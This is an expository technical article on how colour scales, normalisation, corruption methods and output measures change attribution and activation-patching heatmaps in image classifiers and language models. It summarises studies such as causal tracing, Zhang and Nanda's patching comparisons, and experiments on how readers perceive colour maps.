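In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to detect two defects in barley grains, a fungal infection and missing skin. An explanation of one prediction gives every pixel a score, which can be positive or negative. They drew the same explanation four times, changing only the number that corresponds to full colour.

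The following table uses an invented explanation from an invented set. The last column gives the colour strength of a pixel with a score of 0.4.

| Full colour corresponds to | Invented value | Colour of a 0.4 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of this explanation | 2 | 20% |
| Maximum over the set | 20 | 2% |
| 99th percentile of this explanation | 0.5 | 80% |
| 99th percentile over the set | 1 | 40% |

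Tětková and colleagues prefer to limit the scale at the 99th percentile of scores across the whole image set. They argue that scores from the same explanation method should be comparable between images, which rules out a separate limit for each image. The maximum across the set would also keep the images comparable, but the 99th percentile is less sensitive to outliers.

The same argument applies to a set of neuron grids, such as one per layer or one per task. A shared percentile saturates 1% of the neurons in the whole set, and they may all be in one grid, which can leave the others pale.

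Values shown on a shared range also need a shared unit. Tětková and colleagues tested explanation methods that produce scores on very different scales, so they convert each explanation's scores to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before averaging across methods. This keeps the order of the pixels' scores but not the original distances between them. A grid of changes in logit difference and a grid of changes in probability would need similar treatment before anyone compared their colours.

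The image paper *Feature Accentuation* uses two percentiles as the limits of its shared range. Values below the lower percentile are hidden, and values above the upper one are fully visible. The lower limit removes clutter, but readers can no longer tell a weak value from zero.

### Separate and shared ranges in practice

Bertoldo and Arrustico draw their defect heatmaps with two kinds of range, one set separately for each component and one shared by all components. Both start at 0 and end at the 99th percentile of the values they cover. With a shared linear range, a reader can judge how much each component contributes to the total anomaly score by roughly adding up the colours, except where values exceed the 99th percentile.

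With separate ranges, full colour in the figures corresponds to about 16 for some components and to between 3 and 5 for others. The components that detect defects worst have separate ranges, while those that detect them best share one, so colours cannot be compared between the two groups.

One of Bertoldo and Arrustico's components responds to the corners of every image. On normal training images, where the colour range ends at about 12, the corners are prominent. On test images with defects, the range ends at about 35 and the corners almost disappear. They point out the change of range and conclude that the component responds more strongly to the defects than to the corners. The corners could fade this way even if their values stayed the same, because a value of 12 would drop from 100% of full colour to 34%. However, the images changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of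 the colour range.

### Normalisation scored against a known answer

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) checked four normalisations against a known answer. Their method maps where an image classifier recognises a concept, such as stripes. For this test, they trained a classifier on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and added a coloured square with a letter to every picture (C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras). The correct map for the concept "T" should therefore light up only where the T square is.

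All four normalisations rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. Three take their limits from example images, the upper limit from images with the concept and the lower limit from images without it. One of these summarises each example map by its maximum, one by its mean and one by its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values and so gives high values more weight. The fourth uses each image's own minimum and maximum.

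De Santis and colleagues scored the maps on 200 images with each tag and 200 without it, and averaged the results over the last three convolutional layers. The balanced error weighs mistakes inside and outside the square. Soft overlap is a continuous version of Jaccard similarity between the map and the square. The last column gives the average map value on images without the tag, where it should be zero.

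| Tag | Limits | Balanced error (lower is better) | Soft overlap (higher is better) | Mean value without the tag (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Contraharmonic mean | 0.0449 | 0.4252 | 0.0028 |
| C | Maximum | 0.0496 | 0.4601 | 0.0001 |
| C | Mean | 0.1055 | 0.2459 | 0.0337 |
| C | Each image's own | 0.0419 | 0.3995 | 0.4406 |
| T | Contraharmonic mean | 0.0430 | 0.4460 | 0.0012 |
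| T | Maximum | 0.0584 | 0.4449 | 0.0003 |
| T | Mean | 0.0982 | 0.2743 | 0.0169 |
| T | Each image's own | 0.0447 | 0.4139 | 0.2668 |

The table omits Z because the classifier had not reliably learned that tag, and De Santis and colleagues advise against using its results to judge the normalisations.

On images that contain the tag, giving each image its own limits works about as well as the best alternatives and has the lowest error for C. It fails badly on images without the tag, where its average map value for C is 0.4406, about 157 times the value for the contraharmonic mean. This happens because the method stretches the highest value in every image to 1, so part of the map always appears bright, even when the tag is absent.

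Giving each layer of neurons its own colour range carries the same risk. A researcher could check for this with a control, such as patches between two prompts that have the same correct answer. If the control grid is as colourful as the real one, the scale is exaggerating noise.

The experiment used one small classifier and artificial tags, and it scored the map values instead of asking people to read the maps. Visual-TCAV uses the normalised map both to display the concept and to calculate how much it contributes to a prediction, so a poor choice of limits can change the calculated contribution as well as the picture.

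Other comparisons suggest that no normalisation method is always best. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) compared several methods on maps used to locate objects in photographs. Normalising by the maximum gave the best result on the OpenImages dataset, where the maximum varied far more from image to image than the minimum. The paper recommends choosing a method to suit the dataset and the network.

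Normalisation can determine whether a result is statistically significant. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) tests whether attribution scores from image-and-text models reproduce where people look as they hear a sentence. The raw scores showed no effects. Setting negative scores to zero produced a significant interaction, while applying a softmax to the same raw scores, which compressed them greatly, gave only one kind of effect in two models.

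### Absolute and signed maps in *Sanity Checks*

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show what can happen when a figure omits the sign of its scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they tested whether maps of important pixels depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They drew the maps both with absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative scores, and computed Spearman correlations for both versions.

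For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Guided backpropagation showed no change at all, so keeping the sign does not expose every faulty method.

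Adebayo and colleagues attribute the divergence to multiplication by the input. A pixel with a value near zero gets a score near zero whatever the gradient is, while a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score. Randomising the weights scrambles the signs of the scores but leaves the outline of the picture visible.

Attribution patching uses a similar multiplication, so a neuron whose activation changes a lot between the runs could have a large absolute estimate even if its gradient is mostly noise. Adebayo and colleagues did not test neurons, but a researcher could repeat an attribution sweep on a model with random weights and compute both correlations. If only the correlation of absolute values stayed high, the figure would mainly show which activations differ between the prompts.

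Later work does not consistently keep the sign. Tětková and colleagues warn that some ways of merging an image's colour channels into one map discard it. A recent benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), deliberately takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This makes it possible to compare where methods place importance even when their scales differ, but a method would get the same score even if every sign were wrong.

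### Recent patching studies

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports the effects of attention heads in enough detail to show where a different scale would matter. It patches heads in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Head 0 at layer 5 has the largest positive effect and recovers 13.2% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Head 1 at layer 17 and head 2 at layer 13 have negative effects that are larger in magnitude, at −25.5% and −18.5%.

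On a signed map with a range of ±25.5%, head 0 would get 52% of the full positive colour and head 1 the full negative colour. A map of absolute values would show head 1 as the strongest of the three but hide its sign. A range starting at zero would clip negative effects, so heads 1 and 2 would disappear and head 0 would look like the main finding.

*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) normalises importance scores for attention heads before ranking them, dividing each score by either the total for its layer or the total for the whole model. Like separate colour ranges, dividing by the layer total can change how heads in different layers rank against each other. For example, a head that scores 3 in a layer with a total of 10 gets 0.30, which puts it below a head that scores 0.5 in a layer with a total of 1 and gets 0.50.

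## Experiments on how readers judge colour-coded figures

Redrawing a figure shows how much its colours can change, but only experiments with people can show whether readers then reach different conclusions. The experiments described here used heatmaps of photographs, maps of climate data and invented patterns, but not patching effects, so their relevance to neuron figures depends on the participants' tasks.

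### Three tasks for a reader

A display that helps with one reading task can hinder another. In the eight-neuron table, a reader may look for the cell with the largest effect, A, or estimate how much larger it is than the runner-up, F. A reader may also compare two panels, for example to see whether layers 10 and 20 have different patterns.

Readers can find A, the strongest cell, as long as it stands out. To estimate how much stronger A is than F, they have to use the colour bar to turn colours back into numbers. To compare panels, they have to take in two whole patterns and decide which differences are more than noise.

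Researchers mainly search a heatmap from an exploratory sweep for strong cells, because they want candidates to examine. But a reader has to estimate ratios to check a caption's claim that a few neurons dominate, and compare panels to see whether denoising and noising highlight the same neurons.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) is the study closest to neuron attribution, because its figures explain a neural network's predictions. The figures are saliency maps, which score every pixel of a photograph by its importance to an image classifier. All the maps came from Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, low-resolution scores.

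The researchers recruited 90 people, 41 of them college students and the rest from an online panel, and assigned 30 to each of three displays. A binary mask shows only the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold. A contour display draws five curves of equal score, evenly spaced between a chosen minimum and the highest score. A heatmap colours every pixel on a linear scale from dark to bright and clips scores outside a lower and an upper limit.

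In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with one object outlined, next to nine versions of the same saliency map. The versions differed only in the threshold, the minimum or the two limits. Participants selected every version that faithfully captured the object, which could be none or all nine. Zhao and colleagues showed nine at once because, in early tests with one version at a time, the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of presentation. Readers of a published figure, however, normally see only one version.

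The maps were deliberately ambiguous. Some covered the object and much else, some covered only part of the object, and some covered part of the object and some of the area outside it. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap as the Jaccard similarity between the object's pixels and the pixels that scored above the midpoint of the map's range.

Display type had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how strongly participants responded to better overlap. The table shows how many more versions they accepted for each 0.1 rise in overlap, and how many they accepted on average when the map covered too much.

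| Display | Extra versions per 0.1 of overlap | Versions accepted when the map covers too much |
|---|---|---|
| Binary mask | 0.44 | 2.63 |
| Contours | 0.85 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 3.90 |

The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, although participants found contours more mentally demanding. Zhao and colleagues think that participants who saw heatmaps or contours discounted the weaker regions, which a mask does not distinguish from the strong ones. One participant accepted six heatmaps for a photograph of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks of the same scores. Like a mask, a list of top neurons without their effects gives the reader no way to discount the weaker entries.

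Participants also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (3.59 on average) than of maps that covered too little (2.41). Researchers who expect certain neurons to matter might similarly accept a grid that highlights those neurons along with many others. This is a guess, because the participants were shown an outline of the correct region, which readers of a neuron grid don't have.

Among the heatmap settings, the lower limit influenced readers' judgements most. The width of the range had little effect if its midpoint stayed the same, so readers made similar judgements with a range of 0 to 1 and with narrower ranges centred on 0.5. But a score of 0.6 sits at 60% of the scale when the range is 0 to 1, and at 75% when it is 0.3 to 0.7. Changing the width could therefore mislead readers estimating how strong the pixels are, even if it hardly affects their judgements about where the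 strong pixels are.

This experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how readers find strong regions. Participants did not estimate how much larger one score was than another. They also did not compare different patterns, since the nine panels showed the same data.

### Perceptual uniformity and estimating differences

A colour map is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour anywhere on the scale. In the example from NASA (2013), the difference between 1 and 2 should look the same as the difference between 11 and 12. Rainbow maps, which run through the hues of the spectrum, are usually not perceptually uniform. They exaggerate contrast around bright cyan and yellow, so a small step there can look like a boundary in the data.

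A perceptually uniform palette makes equal differences in effect look equal only if the scale is linear. Suppose a researcher uses such a palette to show positive effects from 0 to 0.40. On a linear scale, every step of 0.01 covers 2.5% of the palette. On a square-root scale, the step from 0 to 0.01 covers 15.8%, while the step from 0.39 to 0.40 covers only 1.3%. The same difference in effect would look about 13 times as large at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

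*Science in a Blink* (2024), a study of how people judge averages at a glance, points out that the recommendation to use uniform colour maps assumes viewers mentally translate differences in colour into differences in quantity. Readers do this when they estimate how much larger one cell's value is than another's, but they may not need to when they look for the strongest cell.

Experiments on estimation generally support the recommendation. Liu and Heer asked people to compare distances between colours. *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) reports that the participants judged these distances inaccurately with jet, a widely used rainbow map.

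In *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists’ Objective and Subjective Performance*, Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues (2018) tested 39 climate scientists on pairs of maps. The scientists judged the size of the difference between two maps more accurately when the colours became steadily lighter or darker along the scale. These scales gave no advantage when the scientists compared the maps' spatial patterns. So even with two panels, the better palette depends on whether the reader wants to know how much the values differ or where.

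### Rainbow maps and comparing panels

Reda and Szafir directly tested how well people compare patterns, and participants did best with rainbow colour maps. They were shown four coloured panels, each a random sample from a smooth two-dimensional pattern. Three panels came from one pattern and the fourth from a slightly different one, and the participant had to pick the odd one out. Because the sampling was random, even panels from the same pattern looked different, as two patching sweeps on different prompts would.

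The first experiment had 180 online participants and used 12 colour maps from four families. Each participant saw four maps, one from each family, and completed 22 trials with each, for a total of 88. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time.

| Family of colour map | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% | 67.0–71.1% |
| Several hues, ordered by lightness | 67.4% | 65.2–69.5% |
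| Diverging | 66.2% | 63.8–68.5% |
| Single hue | 63.3% | 61.0–65.6% |

Rainbow maps were significantly better than single-hue and diverging maps, but not significantly better than ordered maps with several hues. The advantage over single-hue maps was about six percentage points.

Reda and Szafir explain the result by the number of colours that people can name. They divide a palette into eight steps, estimate the probability that people would give the colours at the two ends of each step different names, and add the eight probabilities to get the palette's name variation. This is 2.75 for viridis, Matplotlib's default palette, and 4.78 for jet. Each additional unit of name variation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.07, so the odds were about 1.15 times as high with jet as with viridis. Accuracy with viridis was 66.4%, so this is a gain of about three percentage points. Named colours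 may divide a smooth pattern into patches that people can count and compare, although the experiment did not test this mechanism.

People usually worry that readers of rainbow maps will mistake the edges of colour patches for features of the data. Reda and Szafir tested this in a second experiment with 60 people and four palettes. In half of the trials, all four panels came from the same pattern, so the correct answer was "no discernible difference". Greater colour-name variation helped participants detect real differences, but did not make them significantly more likely to report false ones.

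The blue-to-red diverging palette produced significantly more false reports than viridis. It also helped participants detect real differences, about as much as the rainbow palette did. Patching heatmaps often use a similar palette, so readers comparing two grids may readily see a difference whether or not one exists. But Reda and Szafir tested only one diverging palette in this experiment, and their data had no meaningful zero.

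Reda later ran three more online experiments, reported in *Rainbow Colormaps*, which suggest a trade-off. People were more likely to pick out features of the overall distribution with colourful palettes, including rainbow and diverging ones, and more likely to report local features made up of small variations with less colourful palettes. If this holds for patching grids, a colourful palette would help a reader see that the strong effects lie in the late layers, while a less colourful one would help them notice a faint cluster within one layer.

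Borkin and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed heart disease from images of arteries much less accurately with a rainbow map than with an alternative. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a paper on assessing colour maps, cites this as evidence for perceptual uniformity. Reda and Szafir, however, describe the alternative as a diverging map and report Borkin and colleagues' hypothesis that such maps help people find regions of low value. If that hypothesis is right, the map helped doctors find extreme values by giving the critical end of the scale its own hue. This would favour a diverging map for patching effects, where strong negative values are easy to miss.

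Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023, *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*) argue that rainbow maps suit some applications. The case for using one in a patching heatmap is weak if the reader needs to judge how large the values are. A rainbow also has no obvious neutral colour for zero, and people with colour-vision deficiencies may be unable to read it. Reda and Szafir screened out people with these deficiencies, so their accuracy figures do not cover such readers.

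### Darker as more

Readers have expectations about which colours stand for larger numbers. In *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics for colormap data*, Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues (2023) describe one, the dark-is-more bias, which leads people to infer that darker colours represent larger quantities.

Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, studied these expectations with invented data on sightings of alien animals. Participants looked at a coloured map with a legend and said whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. Dark colours meant more sightings in some trials and fewer in others. Schloss and colleagues also varied which end of the colour scale was at the top of the legend and whether the upper label was "greater" or "fewer". They tested four colour scales on black and white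 backgrounds.

According to *New Publication*, Schloss Lab's summary of its own work, people interpreted the maps better when darker colours represented larger amounts. This held on both light and dark backgrounds as long as the colours did not seem to vary in opacity. When they did, there was evidence of a second bias, towards reading more opaque areas as larger amounts. On a light background the two biases agree, because dark areas also look more opaque, but on a dark background they conflict.

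The legend gave the correct reading in every trial, so a colour bar alone may not prevent this kind of mistake. Participants had to find where the larger values were, which is also the main task in reading a patching heatmap. Viridis uses its darkest colour for the lowest value. If a researcher drew the eight-neuron table in viridis with the default range, the darkest cell would be F, which has the most negative effect, and A would be bright yellow. A reader who takes dark to mean more would pick F as the neuron that helps most.

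On a white page, a diverging palette with a pale centre avoids this problem for the magnitude of effects, because strong effects of either sign are darker than weak ones. The bias does not help readers tell positive from negative effects, since dark red and dark blue may be equally dark. In a notebook with a dark background, the cells near zero would be the brightest in the grid and might attract the most attention.

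### From photographs and maps to grids of neurons

Neighbouring points in a saliency map or climate map usually have similar values, so strong values form regions. The order of neurons within an MLP layer is arbitrary, and a strong neuron can be a single coloured cell among thousands of pale ones. Contours would be meaningless in such a grid, and a palette that helps people see regions may not help them find one cell. The order of attention heads within a layer is also arbitrary, but their grids have fewer and larger cells, which makes the search easier.

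Expertise could also change the results. Zhao and colleagues tested people with little or unknown background in AI, and acknowledge that machine-learning researchers might read saliency maps differently. The climate scientists in Dasgupta and colleagues' study were experts in their data, but the palette still affected their judgements of size. Interpretability researchers may be affected too, but none of these experiments measured their error rate.

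Researchers could measure this with the method that Reda and Szafir adapted. The original method guards against false discoveries by hiding a plot of the real data among decoys that could have arisen by chance. For a patching study, the decoys could be grids from prompt pairs that have the same correct answer, all drawn with the same palette and colour range. Colleagues who had not seen the results would then try to pick the real grid out of ten. A success rate of about 10% would be no better than guessing.

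## Patching experiments that change the measure or the corruption

A patching heatmap depends on how the researcher runs the experiment as well as on the colour scale. Two people who patch the same model on the same task can get different effects if they corrupt the prompt differently, measure the output differently, or patch one layer at a time instead of ten. Most of the evidence on these choices concerns whole MLP layers and attention heads, not single neurons.

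### The causal tracing heatmaps

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, drew heatmaps to show where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising without a second prompt. For the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle"). They then restore a clean activation and compute

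effect = P(Seattle) after restoring − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%.

Meng and colleagues' three heatmaps show effects by layer and token position for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. In the residual stream, restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. The MLP effects also peaked at that token, at 6.6 points, while the attention effects reached only 1.6 points there and were larger at the end of the prompt. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token. When they froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers of the residual stream lost its effect, whereas freezing the attention outputs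 caused no similar change.

Meng and colleagues use the phrase "neuron activations", but each heatmap cell stands for at least one whole vector. Each cell in the MLP and attention heatmaps covers ten neighbouring layers, because restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had negligible effects. With 6,400 neurons per layer, one MLP cell can combine the contributions of 64,000 neurons.

Meng and colleagues' text gives no colour ranges for the three panels, so it is unclear whether they share one. Stanford NLP's *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a later notebook that reproduces the method, draws the residual stream in purple, the MLP layers in green and attention in red. Shades of different colours are hard to compare, even on the same range. For the averages above, a shared range would make little difference. If full colour stood for 8.7 points in every panel, the MLP peak would appear at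 76% of full colour instead of 100%. The number of layers restored at once matters more, because an MLP panel made by restoring one layer at a time would be almost blank on a shared range.

Meng and colleagues redrew their heatmaps as line plots with 95% confidence intervals, which confirmed that the peaks were not sampling noise. They also tried other noise distributions and found a similar pattern with smaller effects. These checks support the result only for prompts corrupted with noise.

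They also took successful edits to a middle MLP layer as support for their account of where facts are stored. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found no correlation between causal tracing results and how well edits at a given layer worked. So even a heatmap that accurately shows where restoring activations helps may be a poor guide to where to edit the model.

### Noise or a second prompt

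Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the corruption, the output measure and the number of layers patched together. To their knowledge, theirs was the first systematic study of these choices. Their main tasks were factual recall in GPT-2 XL and the John-and-Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, with further checks on spans of years, Python documentation and arithmetic. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters.

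To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They corrupted each prompt either with noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by swapping in the subject of the other prompt. They then patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. Across group sizes, the peak patching effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly stood out with replacement, whichever output measure they used.

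If each heatmap had its own colour range, the difference in height would disappear, but the flatter shape would remain. Readers would probably conclude from the noise version that a few layers dominate, but might not conclude this from the replacement version.

Replacement sometimes produces a sharper figure than noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave peaks up to four times as pronounced, but the two methods nearly matched on multiplication. Because the difference varies by operation, researchers can't use a fixed correction to convert one kind of figure into the other.

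Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from the John-and-Mary task, where name mover heads copy the name they attend to into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on average. Token replacement keeps this pattern but switches the roles of the names. Under noise, the heads give 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the name movers, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise.

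They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory, but they still recommend token replacement wherever a suitable second prompt exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the effect of noise depends on its strength. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still give the correct answer.

### Patching several layers together

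Patching a window of layers means restoring several neighbouring layers at once and plotting the result at the centre layer. With a window of three, the value at layer 15 comes from restoring layers 14, 15 and 16 together. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* uses a window of five by default, half the size that Meng and colleagues used.

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching each window of layers together with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. If the effects were additive, the two would match. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original causal tracing, the window's peak was higher every time.

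| Window size | Peak of the window relative to the peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

In the other combinations of corruption and measure, the window typically added at least 20%. Patching one layer at a time showed only a weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers may stop corrupted information from flowing between them, or that the layers may carry out a step together that none can perform alone. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

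Windows also blur the location of an effect. If only layer 15 mattered, a ten-layer window would include it at ten successive positions, so the heatmap would show a band ten layers wide.

The same problem arises when a researcher merges neighbouring neurons to fit a large grid on a page. Adding up the effects of patching ten neurons separately can give a different value for a cell than patching all ten at once, so the caption needs to specify the method.

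### The output measure and the last subject token

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the last subject token stands out as much under logit difference as under probability, the metric causal tracing uses. They patched windows of five MLP layers at every token position and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

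| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement as the corruption and probability as the measure, the last subject token clearly dominates. Changing only the measure to logit difference reduces its lead to 22%. With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens have the larger total, so a claim that the last token matters most would not hold.

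The table also shows that a corruption method can increase contrast along one axis of a figure while reducing it along the other. Noise gives higher peaks across layers at the last subject token, but a smaller gap between that token and the middle ones.

### Detecting heads without judging colours

Zhang and Nanda applied their detection rule to GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, averaging over 500 prompts. The rule picks out heads whose effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. They corrupted only the second "John", either replacing it with "Mary" or adding noise to it. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero. KL divergence, the third measure, compares the model's whole probability distribution with the one from the clean run.

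| Corruption | Measure | Detected, positive effect | Detected, negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
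| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The two corruptions agree most under logit difference, where they share seven of the eight heads that either detects, a Jaccard similarity of 0.88. The similarity is 0.63 under KL divergence and 0.44 under probability.

*Interpretability in the Wild*, which first mapped this circuit, found that head 0.10 helps the model by signalling that a name has occurred twice. When the input is corrupted with noise, however, the head's measured effect is negative, so a diverging palette would wrongly show it in the color for harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda think the noise disrupts the head directly, because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings.

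The choice of token to corrupt can matter more than the choice between noise and replacement. All six combinations in the table miss 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three name movers, although these heads directly raise the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda then left the second "John" unchanged and replaced the two earlier names with random ones. Under logit difference, the rule detected exactly five heads, the three name movers plus 10.7 and 11.10. Of the nine heads that appear in either this list or the first row of the table, only three appear in both, a similarity of 0.33, even though the model, task, measure and rule are the same. In Zhang and Nanda's view, changing the second "John" traces which name is the answer or where it stands, while changing the earlier names traces where the model processes the names themselves.

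The agreement between replacement and noise also depends on the task. When GPT-2 small completed spans of years, the two methods detected ten heads in total under logit difference and had three in common. The noise heatmaps showed little localisation.

### How probability hides head 11.10

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Under replacement and probability, the rule misses 11.10. The mean effect across heads is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so a negative effect has to reach

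0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

Head 11.10 has an effect of −0.022, about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean.

The cause is that probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the model gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch can lower it by at most 0.03 on average. To be detected, a head has to lower the probability below 0.003, a reduction of more than 90%. Head 11.10 lowers it to about 0.008, a reduction of nearly three quarters, so it is not detected.

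Noise leaves the original answer with a probability of 0.13, so negative effects can lower it further, and the rule detects head 11.10. Zhang and Nanda also tried a stronger corruption that replaced all three names with unrelated ones. The original answer then had a probability of 0.0005, and measuring probability revealed neither negative head, while measuring logit difference still revealed both.

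The limit also applies to neurons. In a denoising sweep measured by probability, a neuron that strongly suppresses the correct answer can appear to have little effect because the corrupted prompt has already made that answer very unlikely. Changing the colour scale cannot reveal the effect, because it is missing from the measured values.

### The rule on the eight invented neurons

The effects in the eight-neuron table have a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the rule detects effects above 0.34 or below −0.22. Only neuron A, with an effect of 0.40, passes. F, the neuron with the most negative effect, is about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean.

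A's mean depends entirely on 4 of the 100 prompts. If A had no effect on those prompts, the standard deviation would fall to 0.056, but F would still be only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would detect no neurons. The rule removes the reader's judgement about colours, but it uses only the mean effects and not how they vary between prompts.

In a large sweep, the rule can also flag components by chance. About 4.6% of values in a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, whether or not any component matters. That would be six or seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and nearly 1,700 of its 36,864 neurons. Zhang and Nanda detected six to eight heads in each row of the table, so the count alone would be weak evidence that those heads matter. Their detections are more convincing because all the heads belong to the circuit that earlier work had found by other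 methods.

### Why probability makes figures too sharp

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference are also approximately additive. Probability depends exponentially on logits, so adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

For a model that chooses between only two answers, the probability of the correct one is

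P = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD))

Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −6, and patching four components one at a time raises it by different amounts. The last two columns give colour strength, scaled so that the largest effect gets full colour.

| Rise in logit difference | Rise in probability (points) | Colour by logit difference | Colour by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 25% | 5% |
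| 6 | 49.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 95.0 | 75% | 95% |
| 12 | 99.5 | 100% | 100% |

The effects of the four components are evenly spaced when measured by logit difference. When measured by probability, the weakest effect nearly vanishes and the two strongest look almost the same. A reader of the probability version could easily conclude that two components produce nearly all of the effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability, which then levels off. A measure based on the rank of the correct answer jumps earlier, around layer 15, and barely changes at other layers. Measures such as rank and accuracy change only when a component pushes the answer past a threshold, so they suit confirmatory tests better than exploratory heatmaps.

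Dividing by a small probability can exaggerate a peak further. Stolfo and colleagues, who studied arithmetic in language models, used a measure that includes the relative change in the correct answer's probability:

(P patched − P corrupted) / P corrupted

This measure divides the rise in probability by the probability before patching, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as 10, while a rise from 0.100 to 0.110 counts as 0.1. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very pronounced peak that the measure gives for GPT-J and traced it to the tiny probability before patching under token replacement. That probability is larger under noise, so the exaggeration is much smaller.

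### Where logit difference can mislead

Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can raise it, as in the symmetric task where damage alone scored 0.5. Of the measures Heimersheim and Nanda compare, they clearly mark only logit difference as prone to this error. They mark the raw logit of the correct answer as "maybe", and probability and log probability as safe.

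Log probability avoids the floor that hid head 11.10, because a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 is a large relative change. But it levels off as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, and it doesn't distinguish a component that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when measures disagree, but they recommend computing several, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. They suggest a table with one row per patching experiment and one column per measure, which the researcher can use to make many plots. For a neuron figure, one column could hold the change in the correct answer's score and another the change in the wrong answer's score.

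### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Researchers can also test a component without a second prompt by ablating it, or overwriting its activation with a fixed value. This value is zero in zero ablation and the component's average over a dataset in mean ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation "slightly more principled" because zero has no special meaning for most activations. They generally prefer patching with a second prompt, partly because it can isolate one difference between two inputs and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

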